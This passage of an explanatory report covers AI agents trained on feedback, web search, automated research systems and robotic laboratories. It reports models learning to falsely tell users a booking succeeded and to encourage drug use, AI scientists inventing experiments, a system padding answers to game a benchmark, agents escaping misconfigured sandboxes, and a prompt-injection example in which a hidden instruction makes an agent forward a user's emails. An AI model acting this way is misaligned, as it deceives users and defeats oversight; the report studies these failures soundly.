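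In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another task, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings when the model encouraged them, so it learned to encourage them. The model produced varied replies at random, and training reinforced those that earned good ratings, without anyone telling the model to manipulate users.

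When only 2% of the users in the therapy task rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while behaving properly with most other users. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also often failed to detect it.

The researchers then tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

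These results are an imperfect guide to real products because the users were simulated. The researchers built them to reward bad behaviour and described the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which probably made them easier to spot than real people would be. But a milder version of the problem occurred in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

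Later evidence also suggests that ratings can favour a misleading answer. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. People who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported greater trust in AI, than those who heard the case against it. The researchers did not train a model on these ratings, but a company that did might reward it for promoting conspiracy theories. However, the model was much less effective at promoting them when told to give only accurate information, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

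### How far can an AI change people's views?

An agent's influence can be large in open conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, among others, in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than the experts and raised almost three times as much money for charity as the canvassers. The AI systems' advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

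An AI has more difficulty persuading people when it hides its aim. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever it could raise the subject naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation, given to another group at the end, moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point in the first group, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and by about 21 points in the second.

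The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to raise the subject. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and never with 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade. When it did, it typically wrote 54 words about the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But more exposure didn't seem to help. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings had over twice as many conversations in which it tried to persuade them as people whose chats offered the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

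This is reassuring about secret political campaigns, but less so about an agent that influences its own feedback. An agent that asks a question chooses the subject, so it doesn't need to wait for the subject to come up. It only needs to change the next answer or rating, not anyone's politics. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An agent that falsely reports a successful booking is manipulating the user in this sense, and it can earn a good rating if the user can't check the report at the time.

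### Experiments on people

An agent that tries two wordings on customers and keeps the more effective one is running an experiment on them. Companies have long tested products this way, often with no consent beyond a user's agreement to general terms of service. University researchers usually need approval from an ethics board, and consent from participants unless the board allows an exception.

The best-known dispute about AI persuasion research is over a University of Zurich study on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, researchers used AI to write more than 1,700 comments and posted them from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people. In some comments the AI claimed personal experience, posing in one as a rape survivor and in another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.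 For some replies, a second model first guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The researchers falsely told that model that the users had given informed consent.

The forum's moderators learned of the study only afterwards and made it public in April 2025. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible, and that malicious groups could already do the same thing on a large scale. They reported in a draft paper that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments.

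The moderators objected that people had come to the forum to talk to other people and had not agreed to take part in research. The forum also banned undisclosed AI comments. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. Reddit's chief lawyer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish.

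Guessing a stranger's ethnicity and politics is an intrusion even if every post is public, because the person never chose to reveal the result. The claim that consent would have made the research impossible looks weaker now. Velez and colleagues' participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, though not when or on what subject. Knowing this may have made them more sceptical and reduced the effect. The ethics boards at Yale and Columbia exempted the study from full review. The study also required a lot of personal material, including the participants' conversations and, for those who already used AI, a summary of their preferences written by their usual chatbot.

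## How do agents find things out with software tools?

An agent can answer many questions without taking up anyone's time by searching the web or running a program. What other people have written online may be false, and a program's result, though real, may not measure what the agent wants to know.

### One question, step by step

Suppose someone asks an agent whether a museum will be open on the Monday after Christmas.

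1. The model writes a query, such as the museum's name and "Monday opening hours".
2. The software around the model sends the query to a search engine and adds the top results to the model's context. The museum's own page says it closes on Mondays, but a travel blog says it opens every day.
3. The model compares the two. It could trust the museum over the blog and answer no, but neither page mentions the holidays.
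4. The model searches again, this time for the museum's Christmas hours, and finds a notice that it will open every day that week.
5. The model answers yes and links to the notice.

An agent that stopped at step 3 would have given a wrong answer even though its source was good. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a simpler method, often stops there. It typically searches once, using the user's question as the query, and the model answers from whatever the search returns.

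OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was an early search agent. It learned to use a text-only browser by imitating people, and OpenAI then improved it with people's comparisons of its answers. ReAct (2022) needed only a prompt, with no training. The prompt contained a few examples in which written reasoning alternated with actions such as searches. Toolformer (2023) trained a model on text with tool calls inserted, keeping only the calls whose results made the next words easier to predict. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) points out that such methods often depend on good demonstrations, which are hard to collect in large numbers.

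### Training a model to search

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to search without showing it any example searches. Training required only questions and their correct answers. The model reasons in writing and can put a query between two special markers at any point. The software then searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, pastes in three passages and lets the model continue. This can repeat until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of actions. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the correct one exactly and 0 otherwise. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, also trains a model to search without examples of the reasoning.

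The resulting text is a mixture of the model's own words and Wikipedia's, and Jin and colleagues train the model only on its own. Leaving out some refinements that keep training stable, the change to the weights is proportional to

Σ Iₜ Aₜ ∇ log p(wₜ) / Σ Iₜ.

Here wₜ is the word (or piece of a word) at position t, and ∇ log p(wₜ) is the change in the weights that would make that word more likely. Aₜ measures how much better the outcome was than expected. Iₜ is 1 if the model wrote the word and 0 if the word came from a search result. Without Iₜ, a correct answer would also train the model to write the Wikipedia passages that led to the answer, which the model never has to do. Removing Iₜ lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 43.1% to 34.3%.

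The table compares methods on seven sets of factual questions, all using versions of the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Method | Reinforcement learning? | Searches | Average correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory | No | None | 18.1% |
| Prompting the model to search as it reasons (IRCoT) | No | Several | 23.9% |
| Training it to reason without searching | Yes | None | 27.6% |
| RAG | No | One | 30.4% |
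| Search-R1 | Yes | Several | 43.1% |

Without training, the model did worse when it could search several times than when the software searched once for it, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Search-R1 learned to search more often during training, and it improved even on the five question sets that weren't in its training data. On MuSiQue, where each answer requires several facts, it answered only 19.6% of questions correctly, compared with 5.8% for RAG. The training helped a smaller model less, raising its average from 27.0% with RAG to 33.6% at best.

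The reward doesn't subtract anything for a search, so, unlike a value-of-information rule, it gives the model little reason to stop early. It also doesn't distinguish between answers the model found, remembered or guessed. A model that practises on one old copy of an encyclopedia learns little about judging a blog's reliability or checking a page's date.

Searching the open web is harder. OpenAI's BrowseComp benchmark (2025) has 1,266 questions whose answers are difficult to find but easy to check. GPT-4o with a browser answered 1.9% of them. Deep Research, an agent OpenAI trained to browse, partly on similar questions, answered 51.5%. It also used a stronger model, so the training explains only part of the difference. Newer agents have since replaced both.

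### When search results mislead

A page can be wrong because it is out of date. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) gives the example of ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it for a while. Many early experiments supported the theory, but a large 2016 study in several laboratories failed to replicate the effect. An agent looking for ways to improve self-control could easily retrieve the early experiments, along with reviews that treat the effect as real, and propose a treatment based on them. An automatic reviewer might then reward the proposal for its many citations.

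The paper recommends treating failed replications and null results as evidence. An agent can search for them, though it will find only those that somebody published. The example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often agents make this mistake. For everyday facts, an agent can check dates and prefer the source responsible for the fact, such as the museum over the blog. But finding the newer page may not be enough, because the models in Augenstein's experiments tended to keep their stored answers about facts that change.

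Several pages can also repeat one mistake. Suppose the agent thinks the museum is equally likely to be open or closed, and each travel site is right 80% of the time. If three sites checked independently and all say it is open, the agent should be 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 98.5% sure. If two of them copied the third, it should be only 80% sure, the same as after reading one. The agent can avoid overconfidence by tracing each claim to its origin and counting that origin once.

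AI-written papers make it harder for agents to find reliable evidence. *Dead Science Walking* warns that research agents may cite the output of earlier agents as independent evidence before anyone has checked it by experiment. It also reports that GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, confirmed 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Looking up every reference in a database would catch most invented citations, but not real ones that don't support the claim they are cited for.

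King notes that nature, unlike people, does not try to deceive a scientist, but the author of a web page may try to deceive an agent. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions for AI agents in a page, an email or a file. The travel blog could contain, in white text on a white background, an instruction to forward the user's emails to a certain address. The user's request and the blog are both text in the model's context, so the model may follow the blog's instruction instead of the user's request.

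Developers can train models to ignore such instructions or use a second model to filter them out, but a determined attacker can often get around both. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

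Another approach limits what a page can make the agent do, even if the page misleads a model. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues split the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a program of tool calls. The other reads the untrusted pages but cannot call any tools. The software also tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can block private emails from being sent to an address found on a blog. On a benchmark of agent tasks, this system completed 77% of tasks with a guarantee against the attacks it covers, while an unprotected agent completed 84%. It cannot stop a page from giving the wrong opening hours for the museum, because that attack only has to change the agent's answer.

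### Experiments made of code

An agent can find out which of two programs is faster by running them both, instead of trusting a web page. Experiments in code cost little and often take only seconds or minutes. The agent can change one line, keep everything else the same and run the program a hundred times, which avoids the kind of confounding that made the heart drug look deadly.

Agents usually run these experiments in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems, so that mistakes do no harm outside it. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how some agents reached real computer systems during tests that year, in three cases because someone had misconfigured the test environment and left internet access open.

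### The AI Scientist

Machine-learning research consists largely of experiments in code, so it was an obvious field to automate. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. It uses existing language models to go from an idea to a finished paper in four steps:

1. It proposes hypotheses and plans for testing them, then searches the academic literature and discards ideas that are too similar to published work.
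2. It writes code for the experiments and runs it. It starts with a basic version, tunes the settings, carries out the main experiments, and then removes parts of the method one at a time to see what each contributes.
3. It writes a paper from its notes and plots and searches for work to cite.
4. An automated reviewer scores the paper.

In the second step, the system explores many versions of the code at once. It marks a version as faulty if the code crashes or if a model that can read images finds its plots misleading. In each round, the system picks several versions to continue from, sometimes choosing a faulty one to repair and otherwise choosing those that look most promising. After each stage, a model chooses the best version as the starting point for the next.

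The researchers submitted three of the AI's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major AI conference, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One paper, which reported a negative result, got scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance. The researchers then withdrew it, as they had planned to do whatever the outcome.

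This is a real achievement, but the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. The researchers also picked the most promising outputs at every stage, although they didn't edit them. They judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

Lu and colleagues report that papers improve with newer models and more computation, but they measured quality with the automated reviewer. On 2025 papers, which its model could not have seen in training, the reviewer's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones) was 66%, the same as for human reviewers in an earlier study. But the two made opposite kinds of error. The automated reviewer would have accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers, so a good score from it is weak evidence that a paper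 is good.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested an earlier version that extends code written by a person. Using GPT-4o, it produced papers for $6 to $15 each, but five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. One experiment that was supposed to save energy reported better accuracy but used more computation. Several papers contained invented numbers. The system also labelled well-known techniques as new because it relied on simple keyword searches, which could miss earlier work. Newer models have probably fixed many of the coding errors, but Lu and colleagues still list wrong implementations, shallow methods and inaccurate citations among the later version's common failures.

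An agent can also report experiments that it never ran. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) found invented experiments in several papers by a system that extends existing research, even though the system's instructions forbade them. They were usually minor experiments in the analysis sections, where a reviewer is less likely to notice them. Checking only the main result wouldn't catch them. It also wouldn't show whether the agent had explained the result correctly, and *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) finds the same problem in the usual ways of evaluating AI scientists.

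One advantage of experiments in code is that the computer can keep a complete log of what ran. Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents based on Gemini models, checks the numbers in its papers against these logs. According to TechFeed, 30 experts reviewed 150 papers written by AI and found invented main results in 4% of Co-Scientist's papers when it used this check and other safeguards, and in 46% when it didn't. Some of its papers still left out unfavourable results or described methods that didn't match the code.

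### An agent that designed a medical agent

An honest report of a real experiment can still mislead if the experiment measures the wrong thing. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked Co-Scientist to design an agent that answers medical questions. After the initial setup, Co-Scientist worked without human involvement, proposing designs, writing the code, running tests, studying the errors and trying again.

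In *惊！AI开始亲自动手做实验了* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes how the finished agent answers medical questions. It first classifies each question by medical field, risk, and whether it comes from a patient or a doctor. It splits complex questions into parts, then writes 28 to 48 possible answers. AI judges compare answers in pairs to eliminate the weaker ones, and three judges vote on the winner. The agent then reviews the winning answer for clinical mistakes, checks its citations and shortens it. Each question takes about 40 to 80 model calls.

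The shortening step matters because, in early experiments, Co-Scientist raised its score by making answers much longer without a matching improvement in medical quality. The benchmark's scoring did too little to discourage long answers, and much of the gain disappeared when the researchers added a penalty for length. More experiments of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, because Co-Scientist was right about what raised the score.

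With the penalty in place, the agent still beat six leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on two versions of the HealthBench medical benchmark. Three physicians then compared its answers to 106 questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, without knowing which system wrote each one. They rated the answers on nine dimensions, and the agent was significantly better on only one, a lower risk of harm.

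That dimension is important, but the evidence is modest. If there were no real differences and the nine tests were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level, unless the researchers corrected for the number of tests. But with three physicians and 106 questions, the study could easily have missed small improvements on the other eight dimensions. TechFeed also reports that the automatic grader's scores agreed poorly with the physicians' judgements, so the benchmark results are weak evidence of how useful doctors would find the agent.

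## How do AI systems run experiments in a laboratory?

An agent can run a program a hundred times in a few minutes, but a laboratory experiment uses up materials and may take days. The agent also needs equipment that can carry out its instructions and a way to detect when the equipment hasn't followed them. Automated laboratories usually run experiments in a closed loop, in which the results of one experiment determine the next.

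### The loop, step by step

Suppose chemists want to find the temperature at which a reaction gives the highest yield, meaning the percentage of the starting material that turns into the desired product.

1. State what is known. People set the goal and the range of temperatures that the equipment can safely reach, and the system loads any earlier results.
2. Choose an experiment, such as a run at 80 °C.
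3. Turn the choice into machine instructions. The equipment needs a series of exact commands: add 2 ml of each liquid, heat to 80 °C, wait until the sensor reads between 79 and 81, stir for an hour, and move a sample to the measuring instrument.
4. Run the experiment, with robots, people or both.
5. Check the data for signs that something went wrong. The temperature log may show that the heater switched off halfway, or a control sample with a known yield may give a strange reading.
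6. Analyse the data, for example by converting the instrument's signal into a yield.
7. Update the system's estimates with the result and go back to step 2, until more experiments no longer seem worth their cost.

*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) tested an agent on the third step. These mirrors are repeating stacks of very thin layers, and the thickness of one repeat determines how the mirror reflects X-rays. The agent wrote recipes for a coating machine in the fixed format that its control software requires. Before running any of them, the researchers decided that a recipe would pass if its mirror's repeat thickness was within 3% of that produced by a human-written recipe, which they hid from the agent. Setting this standard in advance was especially important because the company that sells the control software was involved in the study.

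The fifth step can catch only what the instruments measure. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) discusses a laboratory that searched for thin films that conduct electricity well. If its model wrongly predicted that a film would conduct well, the measurement exposed the mistake and the loop dropped the film. But a loop that measures only conductivity will still give a high rating to a film that conducts well and cracks after a month.

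### Bayesian optimisation

AI systems usually choose experiments by Bayesian optimisation, which has two parts. A surrogate model uses the results so far to predict the outcomes of experiments the laboratory hasn't run, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. An acquisition rule then uses the predictions to pick the next experiment.

The most common surrogate model is a Gaussian process. It assumes that similar settings give similar results, so it is more certain about settings close to those the laboratory has already tried. Suppose the laboratory has measured yields of 30% at 40 °C, 50% at 60 °C and 40% at 100 °C. Before these measurements, the surrogate expected a yield of 40% at every temperature, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. It also assumed that the yields at two temperatures d degrees apart have a correlation of

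exp(−d² / 800).

This is 0.88 for temperatures 10 degrees apart and 0.14 for temperatures 40 degrees apart. If the three measurements are exact, the surrogate makes these predictions:

| Temperature | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Prediction plus two standard deviations | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 53.6% | 3.4 | 60.4% | 3.8 |
| 80 °C | 50.4% | 5.4 | 61.2% | 2.3 |
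| 90 °C | 44.5% | 4.1 | 52.6% | 0.2 |

One acquisition rule adds two standard deviations to each prediction and picks the setting with the highest total, which here is 80 °C. The added amount is a form of the bonus that encourages an agent to explore options it has tried less. Another rule picks the setting with the highest expected improvement, which here is 70 °C. Expected improvement is the average amount by which the new result will beat the best one so far, counting it as zero if it doesn't. If the laboratory will end up using the best setting it has tested, expected improvement is the value of information from one more experiment, before subtracting its cost.

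Suppose the laboratory runs the reaction at 80 °C and gets a yield of 56%. The surrogate's prediction for 70 °C then rises from 53.6% to 57.0%, and its standard deviation falls from 3.4 to 1.0, because there are now measurements at both 60 °C and 80 °C. Both rules would select 70 °C next from the three temperatures in the table.

*Closed-loop, machine learning–driven optimization of reactor yields in reactive carbon electrolyzers* used Bayesian optimisation to search six settings of a device that turns captured carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. A person could tune one setting by eye, but six settings with five possible values each give 15,625 combinations. The researchers wanted the device to make carbon monoxide quickly and waste little carbon dioxide, so they scored each combination by multiplying its production rate by the share of carbon dioxide it used. The best combination had a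 production rate of 54 milliamps per square centimetre and used 81% of the carbon dioxide, for a score of 44. Other combinations reached a rate of 87 or used 100% of the gas, but their scores were lower.

Bayesian optimisation searches only the settings that people give it. If a reaction needs a catalyst that isn't on the list, the method will find the best temperature for a reaction that hardly works. Its assumptions can also be wrong. The surrogate in the example assumes that yields change smoothly, so it could easily miss a peak only five degrees wide.

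### What language models add and lose

An LLM can suggest the missing catalyst. Because its training data describes similar reactions, it can also start from a sensible temperature instead of three arbitrary ones. It can read an instrument's manual, write the code to control it, and suggest why a run failed.

An LLM usually doesn't provide reliable probabilities, and its confidence may be a poor guide to its accuracy, as the *SciPredict* results showed. It may also choose differently each time it sees the same data, whereas anyone can recalculate a Gaussian process's predictions and see why the acquisition rule chose 80 °C. The two methods can be combined by having an LLM propose the ingredients and ranges, then using Bayesian optimisation to refine the settings.

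An LLM-based system can also predict results that are hard to express as a single number. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, the Google study in which Co-Scientist designed a medical agent, researchers gave Co-Scientist pictures of bacterial colonies grown with different amounts of a chemical, and it predicted what colonies would look like at amounts in between. According to 机器之心, the predicted colonies were too round, but they didn't differ significantly from real ones on three of four measures of shape. A small test can miss real differences, however. Predictions like these could help researchers decide which colonies to grow, but filling gaps between known results is easier than predicting how a new kind of bacterium will behave.

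### Adam and Eve

Robots were running scientific experiments in closed loops long before LLMs. Ross King's group built Adam, a system that started work at the end of 2005. The group reported Adam's discoveries in *Science* in 2009. King describes Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by forming hypotheses and testing them physically.

Yeast contains some enzymes whose genes nobody had identified. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how Adam, a robot scientist, formed hypotheses about these genes. For each enzyme, Adam looked up the genes that produce it in other organisms and searched the yeast genome for similar genes. Each match gave a hypothesis that the matching yeast gene produces that enzyme.

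Adam then used a logical model of yeast's chemistry to work out which nutrients should affect the growth of yeast without that gene. It grew yeast with and without the gene, and gave one of these nutrients to some samples of each kind. If the nutrient restored the growth of yeast without the gene but made no difference to normal yeast, this suggested that the gene normally helps yeast make the nutrient. If the nutrient helped both kinds equally, it might just have been extra food.

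Adam's robots could start up to 1,000 of these experiments a day, and each typically took four days. Instruments tracked growth by measuring how cloudy the liquid became, and software estimated the growth rate and tested whether the results supported the hypothesis. People only had to supply yeast strains and other materials. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* reports that in early work on one group of chemical reactions, Adam chose experiments to minimise the total cost of identifying all the genes.

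Adam confirmed 12 of the 20 hypotheses it tested about 13 enzymes. Sparkes and colleagues verified three of these conclusions with experiments done by hand and found published evidence for another six.

Adam also reached a wrong conclusion about a gene it had matched to the enzyme glutaminase. Its experiments with 11 nutrients supported the match, but the gene turned out to help regulate the yeast's chemistry, which could also explain the results. Adam's model didn't include this kind of regulation, so Adam couldn't generate this alternative explanation. Repeating the same tests would only have increased the confidence it assigned to the match. There is some evidence that the gene does both jobs.

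King's second system, Eve, looked for drugs by using the results of each round of tests to choose which compounds to try next, rather than by testing explicit hypotheses about genes. King considers it the model for today's self-driving laboratories. According to *Genesis* (2024), Eve's most important finding was that triclosan, an antimicrobial used in toothpaste, blocks an enzyme in malaria parasites, including a drug-resistant form of it.

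Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have updated Eve with LLM agents and used it to study yeast (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*). LLMs often have trouble with logical structure, so the researchers constrain the agents with formal vocabulary, learned logical relationships and the limits of the laboratory. Automated equipment grows the yeast and measures many of the small molecules in its cells. These measurements give the system more chances to detect a mistake like Adam's than measuring cloudiness alone would.

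*AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), the university's announcement, describes a system that can find a question, recommend an experiment, evaluate the result and revise its understanding. But King, the study's senior author, says in the announcement that people are still needed to set research priorities, interpret the wider meaning of results and oversee the ethics.

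### Coscientist

An LLM can operate equipment that its developers never specifically trained it to use. *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023) describes an early example from Carnegie Mellon University, later named Coscientist (a different system from Google's Co-Scientist). Coscientist used GPT-4 to search the internet, look up instrument manuals, run code and control laboratory robots (*Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning*, 2026).

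In one test, Coscientist had to carry out two well-known reactions that join carbon atoms. It looked up suitable conditions, chose among the available chemicals and wrote a program for a robot that measures out liquids. The program used a wrong command for the heater, which Coscientist corrected after consulting the manual. Chemical analysis showed that both reactions had produced the intended substances. GPT-4 made the decisions, but people still moved the plates of samples between machines.

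These were textbook reactions, so the test showed that an LLM could plan and run an experiment, not that it could discover anything.

### GPT-5 and 36,000 mixtures

A much larger project tested whether an LLM could improve a process over many rounds. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes how OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston owned by Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to make a protein more cheaply without living cells, by mixing the cell's protein-making machinery with other ingredients. The researchers chose a protein that glows green, so the results were quick and easy to measure.

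GPT-5 designed the mixtures, the robots made them, and GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next set. The analysis and new designs took about an hour per cycle. In two months, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 different mixtures, or about 600 a day. The protein cost about 40% less to make than in an earlier benchmark from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University.

People still set the goal, gave GPT-5 access to new ingredients and dealt with instructions that made no physical sense. GPT-5 tried to use so many of the new ingredients that it specified a negative amount of water. For example, if a mixture should total 10 microlitres but its other ingredients add up to 11, it would need minus 1 microlitre of water. The technicians ran the experiments anyway with a slightly larger total volume, which would have made the ingredients a little more dilute than GPT-5 intended.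 A simple automatic check could catch such a mistake before the instructions reached the robots.

The project shows that an LLM can guide a long series of experiments to a useful result. It is less clear how much GPT-5's judgement contributed, since even a mediocre method may find a good mixture in 36,000 attempts. A good comparison would be Bayesian optimisation with the same ingredients and number of tests. The saving also applies to one protein, and the best mixture for another might be different.

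### Co-Scientist and Robin

In May 2026, *Nature* published studies of two systems that propose medical experiments but do not carry them out. Google's Co-Scientist starts with a research goal that a scientist writes in ordinary language. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes how several agents then produce new, testable hypotheses, criticise them, rank them in a tournament and improve the best ones.

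In one study, Co-Scientist looked for existing compounds that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug candidates* (2026) reports that Co-Scientist suggested KIRA6, which nobody had tested against this cancer. When people tested KIRA6 in the laboratory, it killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy cells.

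Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, also analyses the results and suggests what to do next. Its task was to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It searched the literature, proposed helping certain cells in the retina clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cells and gave Robin the data. One of the drugs, ripasudil, which is already used to treat glaucoma in Japan, raised the cells' clearing activity to 1.89 times that of untreated controls.

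Robin then recommended an experiment to find out how the drug worked. People ran it, and Robin's analysis agent found that the activity of a gene called ABCA1 had tripled. The gene helps move fats and was already linked to the disease. Human analysts reached the same conclusions from the same raw data, which supports Robin's analysis but doesn't show that increasing ABCA1 activity would help a patient.

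Robin took part in a loop in which people did the physical work. FutureHouse's researchers estimate that Robin cut the intellectual work of one cycle from about 900 hours to less than two. That estimate doesn't include the time people spent in the laboratory or waiting for cells to grow. According to Clinical Laboratory International, both teams want closer connections to automated laboratories.

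### A common way to control instruments

Connecting an agent to a laboratory can take weeks or months, because each instrument tends to have its own software. One microscope setup at the HHMI Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, for example, used seven separate programs. In late August 2026, Anthropic released an early version of the Model Hardware Standard to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers. The company says the standard cuts the time needed to connect devices to hours or minutes.

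The standard puts a small program called a driver between the agent and each device. The driver accepts commands to read or write a value. For example, an agent could read a heater's current temperature, then write 80 °C as the new target. All devices that follow the standard accept the same kinds of command, so the agent doesn't need to learn a new system for each one.

The agent also needs information that isn't in the software, such as the weight of a robot arm, which affects how to move it safely. People can describe these details in ordinary language, or an agent can interview them. The driver then produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver enforces.

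In some experiments, an LLM is too slow to make every decision. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, checked with a camera how the beam had moved, and repeated this until it understood the effect of its adjustments. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command. The script is faster because Claude doesn't have to think about each step. It also records what Claude learned in a form people can inspect, and it remains available after the context ends.

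QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, used an agent to develop a controller for its lasers, which have to stay at a very precise frequency and sometimes lose it. The controller restores the frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. This suggests that an agent can write a reliable controller for a narrow task, but without the success rate of QuEra's earlier method, we can't tell how much the agent improved on it.

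Researchers at Carnegie Mellon used the standard to connect equipment spread across three incompatible computers: a liquid-handling robot, a robot arm, cameras and an instrument that reads samples. They could then measure the effects of different doses of a substance about three times as fast as before.

Claude had more trouble when a fault was outside the software. At the biotechnology company Genentech, foam in protein samples caused errors, which Claude treated as software bugs. The researchers had to explain that the problem was physical and needed a physical solution. A person at the bench would probably have noticed the foam immediately. An agent with a camera would still have to recognise the foam in the images or ask someone to look at the samples.

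### Growing crystals in a furnace

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* also describes a collaboration between Google researchers and Haozhe Wang's group at Duke University, which grows extremely thin crystals in a furnace. Chemical vapours react in the furnace and form a solid layer on a surface. Published recipes often fail in a different furnace because small differences in its size, the gas flow or the position of the materials can change the result. Researchers may spend weeks or months adjusting a recipe.

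The researchers gave the Gemini 3 Deep Think model a description of the furnace and the available chemicals. Within minutes, it worked out a recipe and turned it into code that could control the equipment. 机器之心 reports that the group used this method to grow single layers of three semiconductors, molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide, each on the first attempt. The group had never grown the last two in this furnace. At least five repeat experiments confirmed the results.

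Wenbin Kang, a researcher at City University of Hong Kong who commented on the work for China Science Daily (2026), contrasts this with Bayesian optimisation, which finds a good recipe by running many experiments. Gemini could draw on what it had learned about such processes in training. Kang thinks Gemini's method could be vastly more efficient if the results hold up.

Three successes out of three are impressive but not conclusive. If Gemini's recipes worked at the first attempt only half the time, it would still have a 12.5% chance of three successes in a row. The repeat experiments show that the recipes are dependable, but they are weaker evidence of how often Gemini would write a good recipe for a new material. The three materials are also closely related and have published recipes, so Gemini's main achievement was to adapt existing knowledge to a particular furnace.

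The group then tried to make an MXene, a material made of thin layers of titanium and carbon with other atoms attached to their surfaces. The usual methods require dangerous chemicals. One furnace method uses titanium tetrachloride, which is toxic and reacts violently with air. Co-Scientist suggested replacing it with hexachloroethane, a powder that is fairly stable in air and easier to handle.

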